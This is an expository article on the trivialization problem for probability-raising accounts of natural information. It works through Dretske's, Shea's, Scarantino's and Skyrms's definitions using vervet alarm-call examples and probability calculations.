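# The trivialization problem for probability-raising accounts of information

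## From perfect correlation to probability raising

The trivialization problem is an objection to philosophical theories on which one thing carries information about another by making it more probable. For example, smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. Critics argue that, on these theories, every signal has so much content, or such weak content, that ascribing content becomes pointless. The objection is important in the philosophy of mind, where many philosophers hope to explain how a brain state can be about something in the world, starting only from correlation.

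The information at issue is *natural information*, which a thing carries because of its objective connection with the world and not because anyone meant anything by it. For example, smoke carries natural information about fire, and growth rings carry it about a tree's age. *Representational content* is what a belief, a map or a sentence represents as being so, and it can be false. *Information without Truth* (Scarantino and Piccinini 2010) takes this contrast from the philosopher Paul Grice, who distinguished two uses of "mean" in 1957. In the first use, spots mean measles only if the patient has measles. In the second, three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full, even when a distracted driver rings three times in a nearly empty bus. The spots mean measles because of a physical correlation, while the bell's meaning is a matter of convention. Anyone who wants to explain representation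 in natural terms has reason to start from cases like the spots, since the correlation does not presuppose a mind that already represents things.

### Dretske's condition

Most later theories descend from Fred Dretske's book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Call the signal R and the condition it may carry information about C, and let k stand for what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. P(C | R) is the probability of C given R. In this notation the definition that Stegmann, in *Evolution and information*, quotes from Dretske comes to the following. R carries the information that C obtains when

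P(C | R and k) = 1, while P(C | k) < 1.

The first half rules out error. The second half excludes conditions that were already certain, so a signal does not carry the information that two and two make four. Dretske explained the role of k with a shell game. There are four shells with a nut under one of them, and the players have already seen that shells 1 and 2 are empty. When someone lifts shell 3 and finds nothing, this carries the information that the nut is under shell 4 for these players, but not for a newcomer who missed the first two turns, because for the newcomer the nut could still be under shell 1, 2 or 4.

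Dretske also tied the probability of 1 to laws of nature. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he described the content of a signal as a condition on which the signal's properties depend "in some lawful way", and called information in this sense "perfectly objective". Starlight fits this description because a star that emits light of a certain quality must have a certain chemical composition. A neighbour who always drives off just before the bus arrives does not fit it, since a change to the timetable would break the connection.

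Very few signals are as reliable as starlight. A severe cold spell can add an extra ring to a tree, yet an entire discipline dates trees by their rings. A spider's web can vibrate with no prey in it, and a doorbell can ring because a child pressed the button and ran away. Scarantino, in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker* (2015), calls this the Stringency Problem and considers it the most damaging one for Dretske's definition. Dretske's partial answer was that some background facts, such as the soundness of the doorbell's wiring, are stable enough to count as fixed "channel conditions", so the remote chance that they fail does not pull the probability below 1. Scarantino replies that children's pranks are an ordinary part of life near doorbells, not a channel condition, so they do pull it below 1. In 1988 Dretske stopped requiring a law and asked only that something explain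 why the correlation persists, but he still required a perfect correlation, which most real signals lack.

In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián point to a second problem. If a brain state represents a condition only when the state makes that condition certain, the condition always obtains when the state does, so the brain can never misrepresent anything. For a theory meant to explain representational content in terms of natural information, this problem is about as serious as the rarity of perfect correlations.

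### Four weaker definitions

Dretske's successors kept the connection between signal and world but dropped the requirement of certainty. Their definitions are very similar, but the differences affect how much content a signal has.

Nicholas Shea's version, from 2007, has the most conditions attached. Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information* (2015), sets it out. R carries what Shea calls correlational information that C obtains exactly when C has a higher chance of obtaining with the signal than without it:

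chance(C | R) > chance(C | not-R).

Shea adds that the inequality must hold for a shared natural reason, but only within some region of space and time. The first condition excludes coincidences, which Shea regards as explanatorily empty. The second allows for correlations that fail elsewhere. For example, some marine bacteria carry internal magnets that guide them north along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere this leads them down, towards the water with less oxygen that they need. In the southern hemisphere the same magnetic direction leads up. Whether "magnet points this way" raises the chance of "less oxygen that way" therefore depends on the region of ocean.

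Scarantino and Piccinini, three years later, used the same inequality without the two clauses. A signal carries natural information about C only if

P(C | R) > P(C | not-R).

Strictly, this is a necessary condition, but Stegmann reads it as intended to be sufficient too, and the rest of their paper supports his reading. They also distinguish information *about* from information *that*. A ringing doorbell carries information *about* there being a visitor, but it carries the information *that* there is a visitor only if someone is there. The ring carries the information that a visitor is probably at the door, which can be true even when no one is there.

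Scarantino imagines a signal that raises the probability of a condition C from 0.01 to 0.02. On a natural reading of Shea's definition, the signal carries the information that C obtains, even though the odds against C are still 49 to 1. Shea could answer that the content is "C obtains with low probability". This reply works, but it keeps the content true only by weakening it.

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signalling systems evolve, removed the restriction to increases. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, an early draft of the book that he published in 2010, measures the information in a signal by how far its use changes probabilities, in whichever direction. A signal carries information about C whenever

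P(C | R) ≠ P(C).

An alarm call can thus carry information about an undisturbed afternoon by making one less likely. Skyrms later treated a signal's content as its entire effect on the probabilities, a proposal that comes up again as a possible solution to the trivialization problem.

Scarantino's own definition of 2015 adds a third term, the background data d:

P(C | R and d) ≠ P(C | d).

Background data are propositions that someone may or may not know. When we explain what a particular animal does, the relevant data are those available to that animal. In the shell game, the empty third shell raises the probability that the nut is under shell 4 from 1/2 to 1 for the original players, and from 1/4 to 1/3 for the newcomer. Dretske's condition implies that the newcomer does not receive the information that the nut is under shell 4, whereas Scarantino's implies that he receives some information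 about its being there, but less than the original players do. Scarantino also dropped the requirement of a natural reason. If all the coins in a man's pocket happen to be silver, and a receiver's data include that fact, learning that a coin is in the pocket carries information about its metal, even though nobody could rely on the coincidence tomorrow.

### An alarm call in numbers

Vervet monkeys give one kind of alarm call for eagles and other kinds for other predators. Suppose an observer watches a vervet troop for 1,000 equal intervals and records for each whether an eagle was near and whether a monkey gave the eagle call.

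| | Eagle near | No eagle near | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No call | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *prior* is the probability of a condition before anyone takes the signal into account. For an eagle it is 100 in 1,000, or 0.1. The *posterior* is the probability of the condition given the signal, here 80 in 100, or 0.8. The posterior exceeds the prior, so the call raises the probability of an eagle. But the call fails Dretske's condition because a fifth of the calls are false alarms.

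Shea compares the posterior with the probability in the *absence* of the signal (20 in 900, about 0.02), while Scarantino compares it with the prior. This makes no difference to whether there is a raise. The prior is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities:

P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(not-R) × P(C | not-R).

With the figures above, the prior is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022, or about 0.1. Because the prior is a weighted average of the posterior and the probability without the signal, it lies between them. So as long as the signal is neither certain nor impossible, the posterior is above the prior exactly when it is above the probability without the signal.

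The size of a raise is another matter, and there are two common ways to measure it:

- The *difference* is the posterior minus the prior: 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.
- The *ratio* is the posterior divided by the prior: 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

Scarantino uses the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, which turns the 8 into 3 bits and gives zero when the signal changes nothing. The ratio and the difference can rank conditions differently. A condition that the call raises from 0.01 to 0.1 has a ratio of 10, which is higher than the eagle's, but a difference of only 0.09, which is much lower. Any rule that selects a signal's content by the size of the raise must therefore specify which measure to use.

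### Raising is not co-occurrence

People often use "correlation" both for how often two things occur together and for whether one makes the other more probable. Stegmann distinguishes these with a simple case in which B accompanies A 20% of the time. If B never happens without A, then A raises the probability of B from 0 to 0.2. But if B also happens 20% of the time when A is absent, A makes no difference to the probability of B, although B accompanies A just as often as before. Likewise, if B happens 70% of the time both with and without A, A carries no information about B on any of the four definitions. A signal can also raise the probability of a condition tenfold, from 0.03 to 0.3, and still leave the condition unlikely.

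There is good experimental evidence that animals respond to probability raising rather than mere pairing. Stegmann describes experiments in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla exposed rats to tones and electric shocks. When a shock came with 40% of tones and never without one, the rats associated the two as strongly as they could. When it came with 20% of tones and never without one, the association was nearly as strong. But when the probability of a shock was 20% both with and without the tone, the rats hardly learned anything, even though tone and shock coincided as often as in the second group. Probability raising does not fully explain learning, however. A rat that has already learned to expect a shock from a noise will not learn to expect it from a light that comes on with the noise, although the light also raises the probability of the shock.

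### Objective probabilities

The probabilities in these definitions cannot be anyone's actual degrees of belief. If they were, a theory that explained belief in terms of information would be circular, as Stegmann points out, because it would explain belief in terms of belief. There would also be no fact about what a call indicates, because two listeners with the same evidence could differ in their confidence, and the same call would then carry different information for each.

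Finding a suitable objective reading is harder than ruling out the subjective one. If probability is relative frequency, the answer depends on which population one counts, as it did for the bacteria, and a one-off event has no meaningful frequency. If probability is a physical tendency to bring something about, the direction is wrong, since an alarm call has no tendency to produce an eagle. Scarantino favours two other readings, on which a probability is either the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis or the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. The second still mentions belief, but the rational degree of belief does not depend on what anyone actually believes, and it is fixed once the signal and the data are. Scarantino accepts that information is then relative to a receiver's data, much as a car's speed is relative to an observer, and he gives up Dretske's hope of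 a wholly mind-independent notion. Stegmann thinks it is still an open question whether such readings are adequate. The trivialization problem arises whether or not they are, because the surplus of content follows from rules that all these kinds of probability obey.

### The surplus

Artiga and Sebastián illustrate the surplus with photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells of the eye. Activity in a photoreceptor raises the probability that photons are striking the retina, but also that the sun is out, that the owner of the eye is awake, and that the shops are open. Shea's demand for a natural reason does not obviously exclude the shops, since the time of day explains both the light and the opening hours. The trivialization problem is that a signal raises the probability of so many conditions that probability raising alone cannot determine which of them the signal is about. If all of them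 count as content, or if the content is only that each is somewhat more likely than before, then ascribing content to the signal seems to tell us almost nothing.

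## Why every signal raises the probability of countless conditions

Stegmann illustrates the surplus with the vervets' eagle call. The call makes it more likely that an eagle is approaching, but also that a feathered animal is approaching, that an object with two eyes is approaching, and that other vervets are running into the bushes. When the ethologists Robert Seyfarth and Dorothy Cheney describe the information in the call, they mention only an eagle or aerial predator. Stegmann concludes that by "information" they must mean something other than probability raising, since otherwise they would list the other conditions too.

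On Stegmann's list, feathers and eyes come with being an eagle, whereas the running is an effect of the call. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, sort the rivals to a content X into logical and causal ones. The logical rivals are a weaker condition, "X or Y", and a stronger one, "X and Z". The causal rivals are an earlier event that causes X and a later event that X causes on the way to the signal. A signal that raises the probability of X often raises the probability of all four kinds of rival, and elementary probability theory is enough to explain why.

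### A fuller alarm call

The table of 1,000 intervals grouped everything other than an eagle in one column. A more structured case with its own figures makes the surplus easier to measure.

Suppose that at any moment exactly one of three conditions holds near the troop: an eagle is present (E), with probability 0.1; a harmless vulture is present (V), also with probability 0.1; or neither is, with probability 0.8. A set of conditions like this, exactly one of which must hold, is called a *source partition*. When a monkey on lookout watches the sky, a certain pattern, S, appears on its retina with probability 0.9 if an eagle is near, 0.3 if a vulture is near, and 0.01 if neither is. The monkey gives the call, R, with probability 0.95 if the pattern occurs and 0.01 if it does not. These last two probabilities are the same whatever is in the sky, so the bird affects the call only through S.

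The overall probability of the retinal pattern is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.128. The overall probability of the call is 0.128 × 0.95 + 0.872 × 0.01 = 0.1303. When an eagle is near, the probability of the call is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.856. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of an eagle given the call:

P(E | R) = P(R | E) × P(E) / P(R) = 0.856 × 0.1 / 0.1303 = 0.657.

The same steps yield the other posteriors.

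| Condition | Prior | Posterior | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle (E) | 0.100 | 0.657 | 0.557 | 6.57 |
| Vulture (V) | 0.100 | 0.224 | 0.124 | 2.24 |
| Eagle or vulture | 0.200 | 0.881 | 0.681 | 4.40 |
| Retinal pattern (S) | 0.128 | 0.933 | 0.805 | 7.29 |
| Neither bird | 0.800 | 0.119 | −0.681 | 0.15 |

The call raises both the probability of an eagle and the probability of a vulture, although we assume the two are never present together. It raises the probability of "eagle or vulture" more than that of "eagle" if we measure the increase as a difference, but less if we measure it as a ratio. It raises the probability of the retinal pattern more than that of an eagle on both measures.

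The condition in the third row can be stated without "or". If eagles and vultures are the only large soaring birds in the area, "eagle or vulture" is true exactly when "a large soaring bird is near" is true. Roche and Sober make the same observation about a much-discussed frog that snaps at both flies and BB pellets. Philosophers usually ask why the frog's brain state means "fly" and not "fly or BB". Roche and Sober point out that "dark object" would raise the same question, because all flies are dark objects and some dark objects are not flies. The problem arises because the rival condition is logically weaker than "fly", even when it contains no "or" to make it look absurd.

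### Half of all propositions

Each selection of members from a source partition corresponds to the proposition that one of the selected members obtains, so a partition with n members yields 2ⁿ propositions. The proposition for the full selection is certain to be true and the one for the empty selection is certain to be false, which leaves 2ⁿ − 2 propositions whose probability a signal can change.

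The probabilities of a proposition A and its negation add up to 1 both before and after the signal, so if one rises, the other falls by the same amount. Unless the signal leaves both unchanged, it therefore raises the probability of exactly one of them. So every signal raises the probability of exactly half of the non-trivial propositions over its source partition, not counting those whose probability stays the same.

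The vervets' partition has three members, which yield six non-trivial propositions. The call raises the probabilities of "eagle", "vulture" and "eagle or vulture". It lowers the probabilities of their negations: "no eagle" falls from 0.9 to 0.343, "no vulture" from 0.9 to 0.776, and "neither bird" from 0.8 to 0.119.

A four-way case that Scarantino takes from Dretske provides another check. A source can be in state A, B, C or D, each with prior probability 0.25. The signal changes these to 0.07, 0.8, 0.07 and 0.06. There are 14 non-trivial propositions, and the 7 that include B all go up:

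| Proposition | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| B or C | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| B or D | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| A, B or C | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| A, B or D | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| B, C or D | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The other seven are the negations of these, so their probabilities all fall. Dretske thought the best short description of this signal was that the source is *probably in state B*. The count alone gives no reason to single out B from the six weaker propositions below it in the table.

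The number of propositions whose probability a signal raises also does not depend on how good the signal is. Suppose a nearly worthless signal changes the four probabilities to 0.256, 0.249, 0.248 and 0.247. It too raises the probability of 7 of the 14 propositions, the ones that include A. A better signal makes larger changes, but it does not raise the probability of fewer propositions. The definitions of Skyrms and Scarantino count decreases as well as increases, so on them both signals carry information about all 14. Scarantino calls a decrease *negative incremental information*.

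The total grows quickly with the size of the partition. A signal raises the probability of 511 propositions if its source has 10 members, and of 524,287 if it has 20. Nothing in nature determines how finely to divide the possibilities. Suppose someone splits each of the vervets' three conditions according to whether a fair coin in another country lands heads or tails. This gives six conditions ("eagle and heads", "eagle and tails", and so on) and 62 non-trivial propositions. The call leaves the probability of eight of these unchanged, including "heads" itself, and raises the probability of 27 of the remaining 54. A second coin would increase the number again, and coins can be added without limit.

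### Disjunctions

The count shows how many propositions a signal makes more probable, but not which ones. When X and Y are mutually exclusive, the change in the probability of "X or Y" is the sum of the changes in the probabilities of X and Y. The call adds 0.557 to the probability of an eagle and 0.124 to that of a vulture, so it adds 0.681 to the probability of one or the other. A signal that raises the probability of X therefore also raises that of "X or Y", unless it lowers the probability of Y by at least as much.

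Roche and Sober construct a case of this exception in *Disjunction and Distality*. A signal raises the probability of X from 0.175 to 0.392 but lowers that of Y from 0.649 to 0.216. Since Y's probability falls by more than X's rises, the probability of "X or Y" falls from 0.824 to 0.608. If X is "an eagle is near" and Y is "some other bird is near and no eagle is", a call with these figures would make an eagle more likely but a bird less likely. This could happen somewhere full of small birds that scatter when an eagle arrives.

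So the fact that the call raises the probability of an eagle does not logically guarantee that it raises the probability of the "feathered animal" on Stegmann's list. That depends on which other feathered animals are around and what they do. In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji look for extra conditions that guarantee the inference in cases like this one, where evidence supports one hypothesis and that hypothesis entails another. The vervets' case needs no extra condition, because the call raises the probability of both kinds of bird.

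There is no such exception for disjunctions with an unrelated condition. Let Z be independent of X and R together, meaning that neither of them, nor any combination of the two, makes a difference to the probability of Z. The probability of a disjunction is

P(X or Z) = P(Z) + (1 − P(Z)) × P(X),

because either Z is true, or Z is false and everything depends on X. The same formula holds after the signal, with P(X | R) in place of P(X). Subtracting one from the other gives

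P(X or Z | R) − P(X or Z) = (1 − P(Z)) × [P(X | R) − P(X)].

If Z is the distant coin's landing heads, the call raises the probability of "an eagle is near or the coin lands heads" from 0.55 to 0.828. This increase of 0.278 is half the increase for "an eagle is near" alone. Adding another coin's landing heads as a further alternative halves the increase again, and with ten coins it is about 0.0005, which is still above zero. A signal that raises the probability of one condition therefore raises the probability of an endless series of ever weaker conditions, as long as there are unrelated facts left to add.

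### Conjunctions

The corresponding result for "and" began as an objection to the hypothetico-deductive account of scientific evidence. On that account, evidence supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis, together with background assumptions, entails the evidence. But if a hypothesis about swans entails some observation, so does the same hypothesis with "and all lions are brave" added. The observation would then support the longer hypothesis too. Philosophers call this the *problem of irrelevant conjunction*.

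Probability raising does not extend to conjunctions quite so freely. For example, the call lowers the probability that an eagle is near *and* the lookout's retina lacks the pattern, from 0.01 to less than 0.001. The added condition makes the call much less likely, so the conjunction suffers although "eagle" gains. But the problem returns when the added condition makes no such difference, as Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, prove. They count Z as irrelevant when, once X is given, adding Z does not change the probability of the evidence:

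P(R | X and Z) = P(R | X).

By Bayes's rule, the ratio of posterior to prior for any condition equals the probability of the signal given that condition, divided by the overall probability of the signal. Hence

P(X and Z | R) / P(X and Z) = P(R | X and Z) / P(R) = P(R | X) / P(R) = P(X | R) / P(X).

The ratio for "X and Z" therefore equals the ratio for X. The difference is multiplied by P(Z | X), so it remains positive as long as Z is possible given X. For example, the probability of "an eagle is near and the coin lands heads" rises from 0.05 to 0.328. The ratio is 6.57, the same as for "an eagle is near", and the difference is 0.278.

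Fitelson had proved a similar result two years earlier on the stronger assumption that Z is independent of X, of the evidence, and of the two combined. The newer condition allows Z to be related to X, so the result covers cases much more natural than coins. Suppose that half the eagles are female and that the lookout cannot tell the sexes apart. "A female eagle is near" is not independent of "an eagle is near", because the first entails the second. But the probability of the call is 0.856 for an eagle of either sex, so the call raises the probability of "a female eagle is near" by the full factor of 6.57. It does the same for "an eagle that hatched in an even-numbered year is near", and for any other content that adds a detail that makes no difference to the monkey. The surplus therefore includes contents too specific for the animal to detect as well as contents too vague to guide it.

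Including an irrelevant condition in a conjunction does not raise that condition's own probability. The probability that a foreign coin lands heads is 0.5 both before and after a vervet's call. Pitts (2011), in *Irrelevant Conjunction and the Ratio Measure or Historical Skepticism*, emphasises this in defence of the ratio measure. One can therefore accept the result without believing that vervet calls carry information about foreign coins. The extra conditions that the call makes more probable are the conjunctions.

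### The signal inside its own content

Some of the largest increases in probability are for disjunctions that include the signal itself. Given that R has occurred, "R or W" is certain for any W, and without the signal it normally is not. Suppose a particular bus in Lisbon has a 0.3 probability of being late, independently of the vervets. "A monkey called or the bus is late" then has a prior of 0.391 and a posterior of 1, an increase of 0.609, which is larger than the increase for the eagle. This disjunction also meets Dretske's requirement of certainty, so that requirement excludes the false alarms but not disjunctions of this kind.

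"And" has a similar effect, because "R and W" entails R. Hawthorne and Fitelson point out that probability raising faces the original problem in full whenever a hypothesis entails the evidence, since the evidence then also raises the probability of that hypothesis combined with any consistent addition. The call therefore raises the probability of "a monkey called and W" for every W that has some chance of being true when a monkey calls. W can even be something that the call makes less likely, such as "no eagle is near". The call raises the probability of "a monkey called and no eagle is near", which describes a false alarm, from 0.045 to 0.343, a ratio of 1 / 0.1303, or about 7.67. No condition can have a higher ratio with this call, because the ratio is highest when the condition makes the call certain. By this measure, the eagle call raises the probability of a false alarm more than it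 raises the probability of an eagle.

### Causes

Most signals have long causal histories. Suppose hot afternoons bring out eagles, which soar on rising warm air. An eagle produces the pattern on the lookout's retina, and the pattern produces the call. The call then raises the probability of a hot afternoon if each event raises the probability of the next and affects later events only through it.

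The condition that excludes short cuts comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who called it *screening off* in his posthumous book *The Direction of Time* (1956). An intermediate event B screens off an earlier event A from R when A makes no difference to the probability of R once we know whether B occurred. In the vervets' case, the retinal pattern screens off the eagle from the call. Given the pattern, the probability of an eagle is 0.703 whether or not the monkey calls. A listener who already knew the state of the caller's retina would learn nothing more about the eagle from the call.

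Let the *gap* between two events be the probability of the later one with the earlier one, minus its probability without it. Under screening off, A can affect R only by affecting B, so

P(R | A) = P(R | not-B) + P(B | A) × [P(R | B) − P(R | not-B)].

The formula for not-A is the same, with P(B | not-A) in place of P(B | A). Subtracting gives a result that Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, derive from Reichenbach's work:

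P(R | A) − P(R | not-A) = [P(B | A) − P(B | not-A)] × [P(R | B) − P(R | not-B)].

Increases in probability multiply along a chain. If heat adds 0.5 to the probability of an eagle, the eagle adds 0.8 to the probability of the pattern, and the pattern adds 0.9 to the probability of the call, then heat adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 to the probability of the call. The same rule holds for the figures behind the alarm-call table, where an eagle adds 0.8578 to the probability of the pattern and the pattern adds 0.94 to the probability of the call. The product, 0.806, equals the difference between the probability of a call with an eagle (0.856) and without one (0.050).

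These gaps run from cause to signal, while information runs from signal to cause. But probability raising works in both directions. "A raises the probability of R" and "R raises the probability of A" are both equivalent to

P(A and R) > P(A) × P(R).

Since a product of positive numbers is positive, the call raises the probability of every link in the chain. The effect shrinks with distance but does not disappear. With a gap of 0.9 at each step, the overall gap is about 0.35 after 10 steps and 0.005 after 50. Two negative gaps also multiply to a positive one, so the call raises the probability of whatever keeps away the things that deter eagles. This is why probability raising alone does not solve the distality problem, which is to explain why a state means one link in the chain and not a nearer or farther one.

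Without screening off, the inference can fail. Suppose that half of all afternoons are hot, and that an eagle is near on 15% of hot afternoons and 5% of cool ones. On cool afternoons the monkeys sit in the open and respond to 95% of eagles with a call. On hot ones they rest in the shade and respond to only 30%. In either weather, they give false alarms on 1% of afternoons without an eagle. Heat makes eagles more likely, and eagles make calls more likely. But the probability of a call is 5.35% on hot afternoons and 5.7% on cool ones, so a call makes a hot afternoon slightly *less* likely. This is because heat also keeps the monkeys in the shade, where they miss more eagles, and that lowers the probability of a call by more than the extra eagles raise it.

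This limits the surplus less than one might expect, because strict screening off is sufficient but not necessary for support to carry over from link to link. Ellery Eells and Sober (1983), in *Probabilistic Causality and the Question of Transitivity*, proved a sufficient condition for probabilistic causation to carry over in this way, and Tomoji Shogenji noted twenty years later that screening off does the same for probabilistic support. Patrick Suppes and William Roche independently found a weaker condition, which allows A to affect R other than through B as long as this never lowers the probability of R. Atkinson and Peijnenburg weaken it further, allowing this separate effect to lower the probability of R when B occurs if it makes up for this when B does not occur. The inference is at risk only when the effects that bypass B lower the probability of R on balance, as the shade does.

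Under the Suppes–Roche condition, the effect need not fade with distance either. Atkinson and Peijnenburg's example is haemophilia among Queen Victoria's descendants. Her son Leopold had the disease, his daughter Alice carried the gene for it, and Alice's son Rupert had the disease. A carrier's son has an even chance of inheriting it. But if we know only that Leopold had the disease, Alice might have had it too, in which case Rupert would have been certain to inherit it. Rupert's illness is therefore more probable given Leopold's illness than given that Alice was a carrier. The ratio measure gives the same value in both directions, so Rupert's illness multiplies the probability that his grandfather was ill by more than it multiplies the probability that his mother was a carrier.

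### Effects and side effects

The rule for chains also applies to events after the signal. If the call makes other vervets more likely to run for the bushes, it raises the probability of whatever their running causes. A signal is therefore informative about its consequences as well as its causes.

It is also informative about events that are neither. Suppose that eagles, but not vultures, make nearby hyraxes (small mammals that eagles also hunt) run under the rocks. A hyrax runs with probability 0.7 when an eagle is near and 0.1 otherwise, and it pays no attention to the monkeys. The call does not cause the hyrax to run, and the hyrax does not cause the call. But both depend on the eagle, and once the presence of an eagle is settled, neither makes a difference to the other. The raise for the hyrax is then the gap between eagle and hyrax multiplied by the raise for the eagle:

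(0.7 − 0.1) × 0.557 = 0.334.

The call thus raises the probability of a running hyrax from 0.16 to 0.494. Reichenbach proved that, in general, two effects of a common cause raise each other's probability if the cause raises the probability of both and screens them off from each other. The open shops in Artiga and Sebastián's example fit this pattern. Every cause of the call has other effects, which have effects of their own.

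Shea's demand for a natural reason excludes few of these causally connected conditions. A stricter rule would admit only conditions that can cause the signal. The theories that Roche and Sober test in *Disjunction and Distality* all include this restriction. It excludes the hyraxes, the shops, the running vervets and the call itself, but not the hot afternoon, the retinal pattern or the vulture, all of which can cause a call.

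## Whether having many contents is a defect

The trivialization problem combines three complaints, which apply to different theories: that a signal has too many contents, that its content can never be false, and that its content is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens, such as "an eagle is near or no eagle is near".

The objection that a signal has too many contents applies to any theory on which each condition the signal makes more probable is a separate content. Shea's definition and Scarantino and Piccinini's definition both have this consequence.

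Artiga and Sebastián pointed out that the complaint about falsehood applies to Dretske. It also applies to Scarantino and Piccinini, for whom even a false alarm carries the true information that an eagle is *probably* near. Shea's definition escapes it, at least if read literally. Stegmann explains that Shea allows a particular call to carry the information that an eagle is near because calls of that type raise the probability that one is. A false alarm then carries false information. Critics object to this too, because philosophers usually reserve falsehood for representational content.

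The complaint about tautology applies only to Skyrms's rule for turning probabilities into a proposition. Dretske's definition rules out tautologies because it requires that the condition was uncertain before the signal.

### Information as raw material

One reply to the complaint about number accepts the surplus but denies that it matters. The argument has four premises:

1. Natural information is a relation between a signal and a condition, and it holds whether or not any animal makes use of it.
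2. One thing can stand in the same relation to many others without any fault in the relation. A town can be near a hundred villages.
3. Representational content requires something more than natural information, such as a history in which responding to the signal helped animals to survive.
4. This further ingredient selects what the signal represents from among the many conditions that it carries information about.

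If all four premises are true, a theory of natural information does not have to select a single condition. Shea accepts that a signal carries information about every condition whose probability it raises, and he appeals to natural selection to explain how some of this information becomes representational content. Scarantino offers his definition as only a starting point for theories of representation. He would qualify the first premise, because he thinks information is relative to the background data of some possible receiver, but he agrees that information can exist without anyone using it.

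The best support for the second premise comes from the way probability raising explains behaviour. On Stegmann's account of evolved responses, a signal made some condition more probable in the past. Animals that adjusted to the condition when they perceived the signal left more offspring, so their descendants respond to the signal now. This explains why vervets take cover when they hear the eagle call, provided that the call made eagles more probable. The call also made running hyraxes more probable, but the explanation still holds because hiding from hyraxes brought no benefit.

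The fourth premise, that some further ingredient will select the right condition, is harder to support, because nothing in the theory of information guarantees that any ingredient can. Scarantino says that he will not discuss how to get from natural information to representation. The reply therefore moves the trivialization problem to another theory without solving it.

Skyrms cannot use the reply, because he rejects the third premise. He thinks all meaning is natural meaning, so there is no second kind of content for a further theory to explain. If a signal has a definite content, he has to find it in the probabilities.

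Stegmann's own objection is about what scientists mean by "information". He says a theory might explain how animals benefit from probability raising, or it might explain the concept scientists use. The surplus of contents is harmless in the first task but not in the second, since ethologists ascribe a single content to the eagle call. According to Stegmann, this is because Seyfarth and Cheney treat the information in the call as interchangeable with the content of the mental representation it produces in a listener, and the call makes the listener think only of an aerial predator.

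Scarantino can accept much of this. He allows that scientists sometimes use "information" to mean that a signal represents something, so he can say that the single content ethologists assign to the eagle call is representational, as the third premise suggests. But he also claims that his definition captures the role of information in the sciences of the mind, and the eagle call is the first of his six examples. If ethologists mean representation when they discuss the call, the example gives little support to that claim.

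The honeybee dance is a better case for him. Stegmann thinks researchers regard the dance as carrying information about the location of food whether or not other bees use it, so here they could simply mean probability raising. But the dance also makes it more probable that worker bees will fly there, and researchers do not count this as part of its information. Stegmann suggests they may reserve the word "information" for conditions that explain something. So even here, a probability-raising account needs a principle for selecting contents if it is to match what scientists say.

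### One profile in place of many contents

Skyrms's proposal is to treat a signal's entire effect on the probabilities as a single content. For each member of a source partition, he takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, as Scarantino does, and he lists the results in order as a vector. An entry of 1 means that the signal doubles the probability of that member, and −1 means that it halves it. If the signal rules a member out completely, the entry is −∞. For the eagle call, with the partition "eagle, vulture, neither", the ratios of 6.57, 2.24 and 0.15 give the vector

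(2.72, 1.16, −2.75).

Someone who knows the three priors can calculate the effect of the call on every other proposition over this partition, because each entry yields a posterior, and adding posteriors gives the probability of a disjunction such as "eagle or vulture". With a partition of 20 members, 20 numbers replace a list of the 524,287 propositions whose probability a signal raises.

This is a good but limited answer to the complaint about number. The sentence "an eagle is near" entails "an eagle or a vulture is near" and countless other sentences, but nobody concludes that it has too many contents, because the entailed sentences all follow from one content. Similarly, the many propositions whose probability is raised follow from one profile of probabilities.

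Scarantino thinks that Skyrms's vector leaves out both the conditions it is about and their posteriors. Two signals about entirely different matters could therefore have the same content, such as (1, 3.4, −1, −1), though Scarantino admits that Skyrms could correct this by adding labels. Without the posteriors, an entry of 1 could mean a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8, and a monkey deciding whether to run needs to know which.

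Posteriors are not enough by themselves either. Every condition has some probability after a signal, even if the signal changed nothing, so a theory that identified content with posteriors would give content to useless signals. Scarantino therefore includes both figures for each condition. In Dretske's four-state case, where the priors are equal, the following table gives the signal's content.

| State | Change (bits) | Posterior |
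|---|---|---|
| A | −1.84 | 0.07 |
| B | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| C | −1.84 | 0.07 |
| D | −2.06 | 0.06 |

The numbers do not have to be exact. In Scarantino's informal version, the eagle call strongly supports the presence of an eagle and makes it very probable. It also counts strongly against the presence of other predators and against there being no predator.

The posterior and the change together determine the prior, so a signal's content depends on how common each condition is as well as on how the animals behave. Suppose the vervets move to a valley where an eagle is near half the time, a vulture is still near a tenth of the time, and neither is near the rest of the time. They call exactly as before. The call now raises the probability of an eagle from 0.5 to 0.921. It lowers the probability of a vulture from 0.1 to 0.063, although it more than doubled that probability in the old territory.

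In *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, Isaac (2018) accepts this kind of dependence. In a world with constant fire and only occasional smoke, he says, smoke would not mean fire. Isaac defends a more general version of Skyrms's vector. Skyrms gives content only to signals, and the entries in his vectors concern only states of the world. Isaac starts with a set of events whose probabilities are related in stable ways and gives each event a vector with an entry for every event in the set. The vector for smoke has high entries for fire, danger and low visibility, and a strongly negative one for a thunderstorm. He calls it "a feature, not a bug" that every event has content. We can still divide events into signs and things signified, but the division depends on who is using them. Smoke is usually a sign of fire, but for someone looking through the window of a fire-resistant door, fire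 is a sign of smoke.

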